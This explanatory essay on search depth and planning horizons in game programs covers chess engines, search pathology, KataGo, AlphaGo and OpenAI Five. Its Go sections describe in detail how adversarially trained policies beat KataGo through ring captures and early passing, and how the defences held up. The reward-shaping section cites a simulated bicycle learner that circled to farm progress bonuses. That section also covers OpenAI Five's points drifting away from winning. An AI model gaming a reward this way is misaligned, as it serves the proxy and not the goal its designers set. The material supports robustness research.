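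This is weak evidence about which engine is closer to perfect play. Stockfish's network is small and shallow because it has to run quickly inside a deep alpha-beta search, so a test with no search, or a search of only 400 positions, removes most of what makes the program strong. The researchers also set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest its strength setting offered. At lower skill settings, Stockfish sometimes plays a weaker move by design, as Haque's thesis mentions, so some of its mistakes may come from the setting.

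With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network gave up the win in 2,388 positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of them, compared with 57.5% of the positions the network played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues had expected few mistakes of this kind, because human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn. Failure to see a distant consequence is unlikely to explain mistakes in positions like these.

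### Which mistakes come from the horizon

Haque and colleagues sorted positions by what they call decision depth to find out whether mistakes come from not looking far enough ahead. In a won position, decision depth is the number of plies to checkmate with best play. In a drawn position, it is the length of the longest checkmate that any losing move allows.

Without search, the network's mistakes were not closely related to decision depth. They were most frequent at depths where few positions exist, even when checkmate was near. In queen against rook, for example, only 3.4% of the test positions are draws, and the strong network misplayed 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. A network that learns from its own games probably learns less about positions that seldom occur in them, although the researchers did not check how often these positions occurred in training.

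With 400 simulations, the engine no longer made mistakes at shallow decision depths in queen against rook, only at deep ones. This fits a search horizon only roughly, because two other endings kept a few shallow mistakes, and longer wins were not reliably harder among the deep positions. The engine also chose the right first move in the 131-ply win, with or without search. It could not have calculated to checkmate, but its estimate of the position after that move was already higher than its estimates after the other moves.

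In one pawn ending, the engine chose a drawing move because the win lay beyond its search horizon. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. After 1.d4 g5, both pawns become queens on the fifth move. White then gives three checks, 6.Qd3+ Kc1 7.Qc3+ Kd1 8.Qa1+, and the last one wins Black's queen, which stands behind the king on the same row. The network scores the positions after 1.d4 as close to a draw until that final check, 15 plies from the start, when its estimate jumps above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a win. With up to 1,600 simulations, the engine chose the drawing king move. The search began to reach the winning checks at about 2,200 simulations, and from 2,700 the engine pushed the pawn.

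In another position, White has a pawn one square from promotion and must answer a check from Black's rook. Two king moves win and a third draws, but the network rated the drawing move highest, with an estimate of 0.91 compared with 0.85 and 0.39 for the winning moves. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct this error.

The search sometimes replaced the network's correct first choice with a mistake. Haque describes a five-piece position in which White is in check and the network's first choice, blocking with the rook, wins. The search kept that move for its first 36 simulations. From the 37th to the 80,187th it favoured king moves that only draw, and after that it settled on a different winning move. In Leela's version of Monte Carlo tree search, the policy network affects only the bonus for moves with few trials. That bonus shrinks as the search goes on, so the average estimates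 eventually determine the choice. If the network misjudges most of the positions that follow the right move, those errors accumulate and the search overrides a good first choice.

In the examples Haque and colleagues examined, enough search eventually found a correct move. Search was less successful in the Alberta group's work on Go, where certain endgames can be solved exactly by analysing each region mathematically. Their talk includes a position with one winning move. The network of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, rated that move at 10% and three losing moves at 35%, 17% and 11%. KataGo searched up to 200,000 positions but kept switching among the three losing moves and never chose the winning one. It estimated the chance of winning at 30 to 34%, when the true figure was 100%.

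### How deeper search can make choices worse

The computer scientist Dana Nau showed in a 1979 doctoral thesis that searching deeper leads to worse decisions in some games. Beal found the same effect independently, according to a later paper by Zuckerman and colleagues. This is the search pathology that Plaat describes, also known as look-ahead pathology. Until about 1980, nearly everyone who worked on game programs had assumed that searching deeper would improve a decision.

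*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) shows how this can happen, using a family of artificial game trees. In the simplest one, every position has two moves, and when a player can still force a win, only one of the two moves keeps it. Suppose a program's evaluation labels each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If the program scores the positions right after its two moves and tosses a coin when the scores are equal, it chooses correctly 90% of the time.

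If the program looks one ply further, its chance of choosing the right move falls to 86%. After the right move, both of the opponent's replies leave the player winning. The program must score both correctly to rate the move as a win, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so it misjudges the move 19% of the time. Only one reply refutes the wrong move. The program misjudges this move if it scores the refutation wrongly and the other reply correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. The same calculation gives a chance of 83% at three plies, 77% at four and 67% at six.

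As the search deepens, the two moves also become more likely to receive equal scores, so the choice between them must be random. Nau proved that for almost every evaluation function of this type, and for all but finitely many trees in the family, the chance of a correct decision approaches that of picking a move at random. Only a search that reaches the end of the game avoids this problem.

Deeper search can lead to worse choices even when evaluations become more accurate near the end of a game, as they might in real games. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested this on a game that Judea Pearl had designed for studying search methods. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left.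 The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1. The program evaluates a board by counting its 1s. This evaluation becomes much more accurate as the game goes on, since choosing by the count alone is right 59% of the time with 15 moves to go and 95% with three. Yet with 15 moves to go, searching deeper lowered the rate of correct choices from 58.8% at one ply to 50.1% at 13, about the same as tossing a coin. At 14 plies the program is always right, because the count then settles the result.

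Nau then changed only how the squares got their values. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to every branch of the game tree, and a final square counted as 1 if the numbers on the path to it added up to more than zero. Positions that shared most of their path therefore had similar strength. In simulations of 3,200 such games with 14 moves to go, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% with a one-ply search to 98.1% with a 12-ply search.

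Chess probably mostly avoids pathology, where searching deeper leads to worse moves, because a single move usually changes a position only a little. The replies to a strong move therefore tend to leave strong positions. Even if a program scores one of them too low by mistake, that score will often still be higher than the scores after a bad move. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board are unrelated, so a good position gives no such protection. *Pathology in Heuristic Search*, a 2008 thesis summary, calls this lack of dependence between nearby positions the most common explanation for pathology. Quiescence search also helps chess programs avoid some of the largest errors.

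Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought together the competing explanations for pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions, in *When is it better not to look ahead?*. They found it strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation with few distinct values. It was uncommon in real games but appeared in some parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits.

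### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that Monte Carlo tree search can also have this problem, despite its averaging. They invented games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. This rate ranges from 0, where every move keeps the win, to 1, where only one does.

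Each setting had 500 generated games, each 50 plies long, and the search ran for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices regardless of the number of moves per position, the evaluation or the amount of exploration. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. More search also worsened minimax's choices at rates of about 0.7 and above.

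The averages themselves can cause the trouble. In a game with a critical rate of 1, one of the two moves leads to a won position and the other to a lost one. Further down, each player can blunder, so both branches contain a mixture of wins and losses. By the formulas in the paper, with two moves per position, the difference between the branches' shares of won positions halves with every ply and is less than 2 percentage points after six. A search that spreads its effort evenly comes to consist mostly of these deep positions, so the averages for the two moves become nearly equal. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the search can choose the wrong move for this reason even if it scores every position perfectly, though the proof requires an extreme amount of exploration. Minimax with perfect scores would choose correctly at any depth.

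They also tried to measure critical rates in chess, using 20-ply Stockfish searches in place of the true results. Between 40 and 50% of the positions they sampled had rates above 0.9. This is weak evidence that pathology is common in chess, because the method treats any advantage, however slight, as a win and ignores draws. In a balanced position, a slightly inferior move can lower the score from just above zero to just below it, and the method then counts the move as losing. The paper leaves open whether real games show the effect. Haque's five-piece position is one real example of a search that got worse before it got better, but in her totals for each ending, the strong network made fewer mistakes, or the same number, with every increase in the amount of search.

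### A Pandemic program that planned too far ahead

A chess program can calculate exactly what each move will do. In Pandemic, a cooperative board game, players try to cure four diseases while shuffled cards determine which cities become infected next. They lose if there are too many outbreaks or if the disease cubes or player cards run out. *Playing Against the Board* (Sfikas and Liapis, 2021) describes a program that controls all four players. It drafts a plan for the next few player turns, changes parts of it at random and keeps a change if the plan then does better in simulated games. After 100 rounds, it carries out the first action and plans again.

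The experiment varied the length of the plan, with 100 games played from each of ten starting positions. When the program tested each plan in 10 simulations, it won 40.6% of games with three-turn plans and about 38% with four- or five-turn plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Its win rate fell when plans were longer than five turns, reaching about 24% at 15 turns. With these longer plans, it lost more often to outbreaks and shortages of cubes, near-term dangers that planning further ahead might have been expected to prevent.

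Sfikas and Liapis attribute the decline to randomness, which makes distant turns hard to predict. Representing a plan as a fixed list of actions probably makes this worse. If the list includes treating a disease in London and the simulated London has none, the program wastes the action, whereas a real player would do something else. Longer plans also give the program more to improve in the same 100 rounds. More simulations per plan helped. With 80, the program won 47% of games with five-turn plans and about 31% with 15-turn plans.

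An unreliable forecast favours a shorter horizon outside Pandemic too. A longer horizon takes in more of the real consequences, but errors in the forecast accumulate. If a simulation matches what will happen on any one turn 90% of the time, it matches all of the first three turns 73% of the time and all of the first 15 only 21%. A planner that compares many plans is also likely to pick one that looks better in the forecast than it really is. A player with a poor forecast can therefore serve its objective better by planning less far ahead, even though it ignores some later consequences.

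## Go programs beaten by threats they judged wrongly

Unlike the Pandemic program, a Go program can search ahead without forecasting errors. Some of the strongest Go programs have still lost games because they badly misjudged who was winning where their search stopped.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties left comes off the board. Go players count each stone as a move, so a Go move is one ply.

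### Ladders

The ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. It starts when a stone has one liberty left. The defender adds a stone to escape, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them, leaving it with one again. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches a friendly stone and escapes, or runs into the edge or enemy stones and the attacker captures it.

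In a ladder, each side has only one sensible move at each step, so the tree barely branches, but the sequence can run for dozens of plies. A person can follow the diagonal by eye and check what stands at its end, much as McCarthy's chess player ignored the individual moves of Black's king. A program that searches to a fixed depth is vulnerable to the horizon effect, because each extension delays the capture by two plies and looks like an escape. After 30 extensions, the program loses 31 stones instead of one.

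*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lists ladders among the known weaknesses of modern Go programs, which misjudge some ladders even after thousands of simulations per move. David Wu, who developed KataGo, solved the problem with a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network as part of its input. The network's estimate now takes account of the far side of the board, so the program doesn't have to search deeper. But a programmer can write such a routine only for a weakness that is already known.

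### AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo won the first three games of a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the fourth game, AlphaGo was ahead by its own estimate when Lee played move 78, wedging a white stone between black ones in the centre. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play that move. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted during the game that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the figure fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

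The low probability helps to explain why the search had neglected Lee's move. Programs of this type explore the line with the highest value of

$$\bar V+\alpha P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average estimate for a move, $P$ the probability from the policy network, $N$ the number of visits to the position so far, $n$ the number of visits to the move, and $\alpha$ a constant. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and an untried move needs a bonus of 0.1 before the search will look at it. A move with a probability of 10% gets that bonus after one visit to the position. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets it after a million.

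This can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo searched again once Lee's stone was on the board and still chose a poor reply. It also kept rating its position as favourable for about eight more plies, so it must have misjudged what followed as well. One game is too little evidence to tell whether wrong values or neglected replies contributed more to the loss.

### A ring of stones that KataGo scores as safe

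Much better evidence comes from KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo had learned by playing itself, whereas the attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

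The first attack that this produced was almost a joke. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker steered KataGo into positions where it passed too early. The attacker then passed as well and won on the count. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, when its true rate was 1.2%. The loss was only two plies away, however, and the attack no longer worked once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. (A visit is roughly the same as a simulation in the tests of Leela.)

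The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and retrained the attacker, which found a weakness that search does not easily fix. In a typical game, the attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the small group was in place by move 20 and the encirclement began at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, and it would then have won by a huge margin.

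Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information around the ring in something like a loop, without marking where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and score the ring as very safe. Such rings are rare in ordinary play, so self-play gives the network little chance to correct the mistake.

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
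|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each covers only 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players with about 128 visits or more. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

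The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Increasing the attacker's search beyond 600 visits did not help it. Under the Elo formula, a player who loses to novices should also lose to anyone who beats professionals, but the attacker defeats a program that can beat professionals.

People can carry out the attack by hand. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, and beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. A forum post concludes from such results that *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. That seems too strong if "superhuman" describes typical games, since even top professionals normally cannot beat these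 programs, but it is fair as a description of their worst games.

### What more search changes

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of a game it loses, and often collapses just one move before the capture, when it is usually too late to save the game. In 25 lost games that KataGo played at 1,600 visits, the last move that could have saved the ring of stones came on average 6.4 plies before the capture. In 25 lost games at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 plies.

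With 250 legal moves per position, there are about 15.6 million positions three plies ahead, so even 10 million visits cannot cover every line to that depth, let alone to eight plies. The search has to rely on the network to choose which lines to follow, and the network scores the ring as safe in most of them. Averaging over many positions cancels the network's errors only if some scores are too high and others too low. Nearly every position in the tree contains the same ring, so the error remains in the average.

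Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needs to correct such misjudgments. Their Go expert identified the last winning chance in each of ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. They then tested six positions in which the capture came three plies after the deciding move. KataGo got none of these right with 5,000 visits and five right with 500,000. The sixth needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits.

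Those positions came from an earlier attacker that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The researchers also tested five positions from games that the finished attacker had won against KataGo at 1 million visits. In all five, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

The attacker had learned to set traps that take longer to close. Partway through training, it usually made its capture on the move right after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. At that stage it won consistently when KataGo played without search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Later it left more plies between KataGo's last chance and the capture, and it began to win against search too. Friedel had worked out how far ahead a chess computer searched in order to set his trap, whereas the attacker found the right distance by trial and error during training.

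### Three defences

Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and about 0.08% of its practice games began from one. By May 2023, the original attacker won 5.9% of games against a new KataGo network playing without search, and none of 50 games when the network used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the new networks. It won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring.

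Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The second used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points, and Wu had suggested that this encourages a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. The team trained a new program from scratch with a transformer, in which each layer can combine information from the whole board. They estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans when given enough search.

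| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Two-stone gift | 91% at 512 visits |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring and gift positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring with a small centre | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
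| Nine-round arms race | Ring with many loose stones | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The gift attack is the only one here that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from capturing one in return. This revives a dead group belonging to the attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that the attack needs more precision the further KataGo searches.

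Each defence worked against the attack it was built for. After Wu added positions from the ring and gift attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data, the success of that ring attack at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack stopped working. But the team then found the larger ring with further training that took under 1% of the computing used to train the May 2024 network. In the arms race, all nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days (days of work on one graphics processor) and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, so blocking a known attack evidently takes little computing. However, the networks do not generalise from one ring to the next, although a person who can deal with one can deal with nearly all of them, usually by capturing the small group in the middle first.

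The transformer result counts against Wu's suggestion about convolutional networks. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having trained against it. Self-play training remains a plausible cause, since all of these programs used it, but nobody in these experiments trained a strong program another way to test this.

In the version they published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues report no defence that withstood newly trained attackers. Their tests of KataGo's official networks stop at May 2024, when the project began releasing larger and stronger ones. The percentages therefore don't measure the KataGo that people use in 2026, though nothing in the results suggests that greater strength alone would remove the weakness. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger.

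### A fault of horizon or a fault of recognition

KataGo may lose its rings because the capture lies too far ahead, or because its network does not recognise a ring in danger. If distance is the problem, KataGo should play correctly once its search reaches the capture, and only slower traps should work against deeper searches. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The passing trick stopped working at 32 visits. The ring with many loose stones, where the capture comes on the move after KataGo's mistake, almost stopped working at 4,096. In the attacks that still worked against deeper searches, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came further ahead of it.

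If recognition is the problem, the error should depend on the shape of the group and appear even without search. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The ring is complete in one position and broken in the other, but both have the same living and dead groups, the same leader and the same best moves. Many versions of KataGo's network scored the two positions very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few parts of one layer of the network, and training on ring positions changed those same parts. Wang and colleagues tested only a few pairs, chosen by hand, but limited search depth cannot explain the result because KataGo was not searching.

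Extra search also helped less than it should have if the capture were simply a little too far away. The researchers estimate that in ordinary games, increasing KataGo's search fifty-fold, from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, adds about 830 Elo points. Against the ring attack, a 2,400-fold increase cut the attacker's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, equivalent to only about 460 points. Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern with their strongest attackers. The defended networks needed a larger increase in search to beat them than to beat a copy of themselves with fixed search.

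So the ring problem seems to stem from a failure to recognize the danger, and search depth affects how often that mistake loses the game. To see that a ring is in danger, a player mostly has to count liberties already on the board. The ladder is closer to a pure problem of looking far enough ahead, because its outcome depends on stones that the chased group may reach only dozens of plies later.

One position, built by Wang and colleagues, doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Black's stones stand in separate columns, and Black wins by joining them up and capturing a large white group. A person can do this easily by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connecting any two. KataGo, playing Black against itself, loses 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that it struggles to follow a simple rule through a long sequence without making a mistake. A player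 with a 95% chance of following the rule correctly at each of ten steps would also fail in about 40% of games.

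## OpenAI Five and the discounting of distant rewards

OpenAI Five, a program developed by OpenAI, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It used a neural network to choose each action directly, without search. While KataGo's horizon came from its search, OpenAI Five's came from its training objective, which gave a reward less weight the later it arrived.

In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, or hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about 45 minutes, running at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which makes 7.5 decisions per second and about 20,000 per game, compared with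 about 80 plies in a game of chess. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and with that restriction it beat the champions, Team OG, two games to none.

### How a discount factor sets a horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. It usually maximises a discounted sum,

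$$G=r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots,$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $\gamma=0$ only the next reward counts, and with $\gamma=1$ all rewards count equally.

Two common measures describe how far ahead such a sum reaches. The effective horizon is the total of all the weights, $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The half-life is the delay that halves a reward's weight, so $\gamma^n=1/2$ and $n=\ln 2/(-\ln\gamma)$ steps. Neither is a sharp limit like the last ply of a search. A reward at the effective horizon still has about 37% of its full weight.

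Both formulas count steps, so the horizon in minutes depends on how often the program acts. OpenAI (2018) reported raising $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during an early training run. At 7.5 decisions per second, the first value gives a half-life of 346 decisions, or 46 seconds, and the second gives 2,310 decisions, or about five minutes. If the program had acted on every frame, the half-life at 0.9997 would have been 77 seconds. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of engine control, avoids this dependence by fixing the horizon in physical time and calculating $\gamma$ from it.

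The last column of the table gives the weight of a win 45 minutes (20,250 decisions) away. Where OpenAI reported a horizon in seconds, the other figures are calculated from it.

| Training run | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018, at first | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Early 2018, later | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.002 |
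| Starting agent for the horizon tests | 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| OpenAI Five, final setting | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 0.04 |
| Rewards for winning only | 0.99996 | 1 hour | 42 minutes | 0.47 |

### Training with longer horizons

These horizons were very long for the time. The paper that introduced PPO, OpenAI's training algorithm, used half-lives of half a second at most. Most researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected long games to require new methods, such as splitting the task into subgoals.

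Over the ten months of training that led to the match against OG, the team raised the effective horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. To test the effect, they took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with several horizons, including the original. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the agent they had started from, up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

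The experiment does not fully support Berner and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI Five could learn actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. Raising the horizon from 3 to 12 minutes also raises the weight of a reward three minutes away, from 37% to 78%, so the improvement may have come mostly from rewards a few minutes away.

A second agent, Rerun, trained from scratch in the final version of the game with the final network design. Its horizon never went above 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The two training runs differed in too many ways to show that a shorter horizon is better. But Berner and colleagues count the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

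We also can't infer how far ahead the network planned from the horizon in its objective. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict later events from the program's internal memory. These networks could often predict which enemy building a hero would attack 30 to 90 seconds later. In one game against OG, they predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. The memory therefore held information about what the team would do, but the program wasn't necessarily following a plan, since a hero walking towards a tower will probably attack it. The method was also unlikely to detect plans for ten minutes ahead, because the small networks learned with a two-minute horizon.

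### Why the program still played to win

OpenAI gave the program points for many things besides winning, a technique called reward shaping. A win earned each hero 5 points, and destroying the ancient earned up to 5 more. A tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5 points, a barracks 6 and each unit of gold 0.006, while dying cost a point. With a 180-second horizon, a win 45 minutes away is worth 0.0000015 points, so a unit of gold earned now counts thousands of times as much.

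At the start of a long game, then, the objective gave the program practically no direct reason to win. It did give it reasons to collect gold, which makes heroes strong enough to destroy towers, and destroying towers opens the way to the ancient. Each of these steps brings a reward soon enough to count. The win itself starts to count later in the game. Five minutes before the end, it is worth nearly one point with a 180-second horizon and 3.5 points with an 840-second one.

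The points come soon after the actions that earn them, but the program also needed a way to learn from delays of several minutes. Its network therefore estimated the value of each situation, meaning the discounted sum of rewards still to come. Training judged an action largely by

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(\text{next situation})-V(\text{current situation}),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $V$ the estimate. If an action earns nothing but raises the estimate from 2.0 to 2.3, $\delta$ is about 0.3 and training makes the action more likely. OpenAI Five combined these terms over roughly the next 20 decisions, less than three seconds of play, so anything later had to reach the action through the estimate. The estimate doesn't restore the weight that discounting removes, however. It is an estimate of the same discounted sum, and a win 45 minutes away barely affects it.

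Two adjustments tied the rewards more closely to winning. The program subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so the two teams could not both gain by collecting gold without fighting. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes. Heroes grow so strong that the late game would otherwise have produced most of the rewards and dominated the training. By minute 45 the factor had reduced the other rewards to a tenth of their original value, which made winning relatively more important.

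OpenAI Five gave up gold to attack towers, which OpenAI took as a sign that it was optimising over a long horizon. But under the reward weights published in 2019, even the tower with the smallest reward gave every hero the same reward as 375 units of gold, so a program that looked only a minute ahead could have made the same choice.

### When more points did not mean more wins

Shaping can change which behaviour is best. A learner trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a bonus for progress, rode in a loop and collected the bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole game the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

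$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If every finished game has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to the same total however the program plays, so they don't change the best strategy. Any other kind of bonus can change it, and the designer would need to know more about the task to rule that out.

OpenAI modelled its points loosely on this scheme, but the guarantee does not apply to them. A team that collects a lot of gold and then loses the game keeps its points for the gold.

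The program's points and its win rate did not always rise together. A member of the team found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the program win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues think that is why training had never found the improvement. At another stage, all five heroes tended to move together along one path and fight whoever they met. This earned more points in the short term but gave up the gold available elsewhere on the map. The team added a penalty for leaving assigned areas, though a later test suggested that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

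Discounting can distort choices even when points depend only on the game's result. Suppose a team can attack now and settle the game at once with a 60% chance of winning, or build strength and win for certain in ten minutes. If a win is worth 5 points and a loss −5, the immediate attack is worth 1 point on average. With a 180-second horizon, the certain win is worth only 0.18 points, so the attack looks better. An 840-second horizon raises that value to 2.4, which makes waiting look better.

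Early in its training, OpenAI Five favoured large fights over building up resources. It tended either to win in under 20 minutes or to fall behind and lose slowly. Its short horizon may have contributed, but so may the shaped rewards and its general lack of skill.

### Why designers keep the discount factor below 1

A game that always ends does not need discounting to keep the sum of rewards finite. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that leaving out discounting also avoids a bias towards short-term rewards. Designers mostly accept this bias because discounting makes learning easier.

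With $\gamma=1$, each of 20,000 decisions shares the credit for everything that follows, including events it did not affect. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted sum is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about half the effective horizon. Raising the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds therefore increases the variance 14-fold, and a program that learned from these sums alone would need about 14 times as many games to judge an action equally well. Value estimates reduce the noise but add their own errors, which build up over a long horizon much as forecasting errors did in the Pandemic program's long plans.

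OpenAI may have run into this problem with a single item, the Divine Rapier. This powerful weapon falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their rewards and skill fell, but they kept improving when OpenAI repeated the run without it. Berner and colleagues suggest that the weapon made rewards so variable that the network could no longer estimate values reliably.

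OpenAI also trained an agent with rewards only for winning and losing and a horizon of about an hour. It learned far more slowly than with shaped rewards but reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a simple hand-written program rates about 100 and the version that beat the team OG rates 254. It coordinated fights well near the end of the game but played less effectively at the beginning. Noisy credit would produce this pattern, since early decisions are the furthest from the result. In an earlier one-against-one version of the game, training on the result alone took about ten times longer than with shaped rewards and reached the level of semi-professional players.

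Later studies describe the same trade-off in other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained networks to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it ran. Higher discount factors took more of the task into account but made learning less stable, and by one measure, keeping $\gamma$ at 0.99 and changing the reward worked best. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) identifies another problem in tasks where a program receives a goal as part of its input. A more distant goal provides less information about which action to take next, and the program may learn to respond to irrelevant features of its situation instead.

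Raising $\gamma$ doesn't always move choices steadily towards the undiscounted best, either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small environment where the best choice changes as $\gamma$ rises and then changes back. This can happen, for example, when one path gives 1 point now and 3 points ten steps later, while another gives 3 points after three steps. The first path is better at $\gamma=0.5$ and at $\gamma=1$, but at $\gamma=0.8$ the first is worth 1.32 and the second 1.54. A program with a moderately long horizon therefore chooses worse here than a very short-sighted one. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) avoids relying on a single discount factor by learning estimates for several and mixing them according to the situation.

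### A different meaning of "effective horizon"

Laidlaw and colleagues use "effective horizon" for a property of the task rather than of the program's objective. They imagine a learner that tries every sequence of $k$ actions and finishes the game with random actions $m$ times after each sequence. If there are $A$ possible actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

$$k+\log_A m$$

that lets the learner find perfect play at least half the time. With three actions, looking one step ahead and playing 81 random games after each action gives $1+\log_3 81=5$.

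A task can have a short effective horizon in this sense even if its rewards come late. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but the program receives all its points at the end. The random games that start with the correct action still have a higher average total, so the effective horizon stays short. If only one sequence of actions earns anything, random play almost never produces it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

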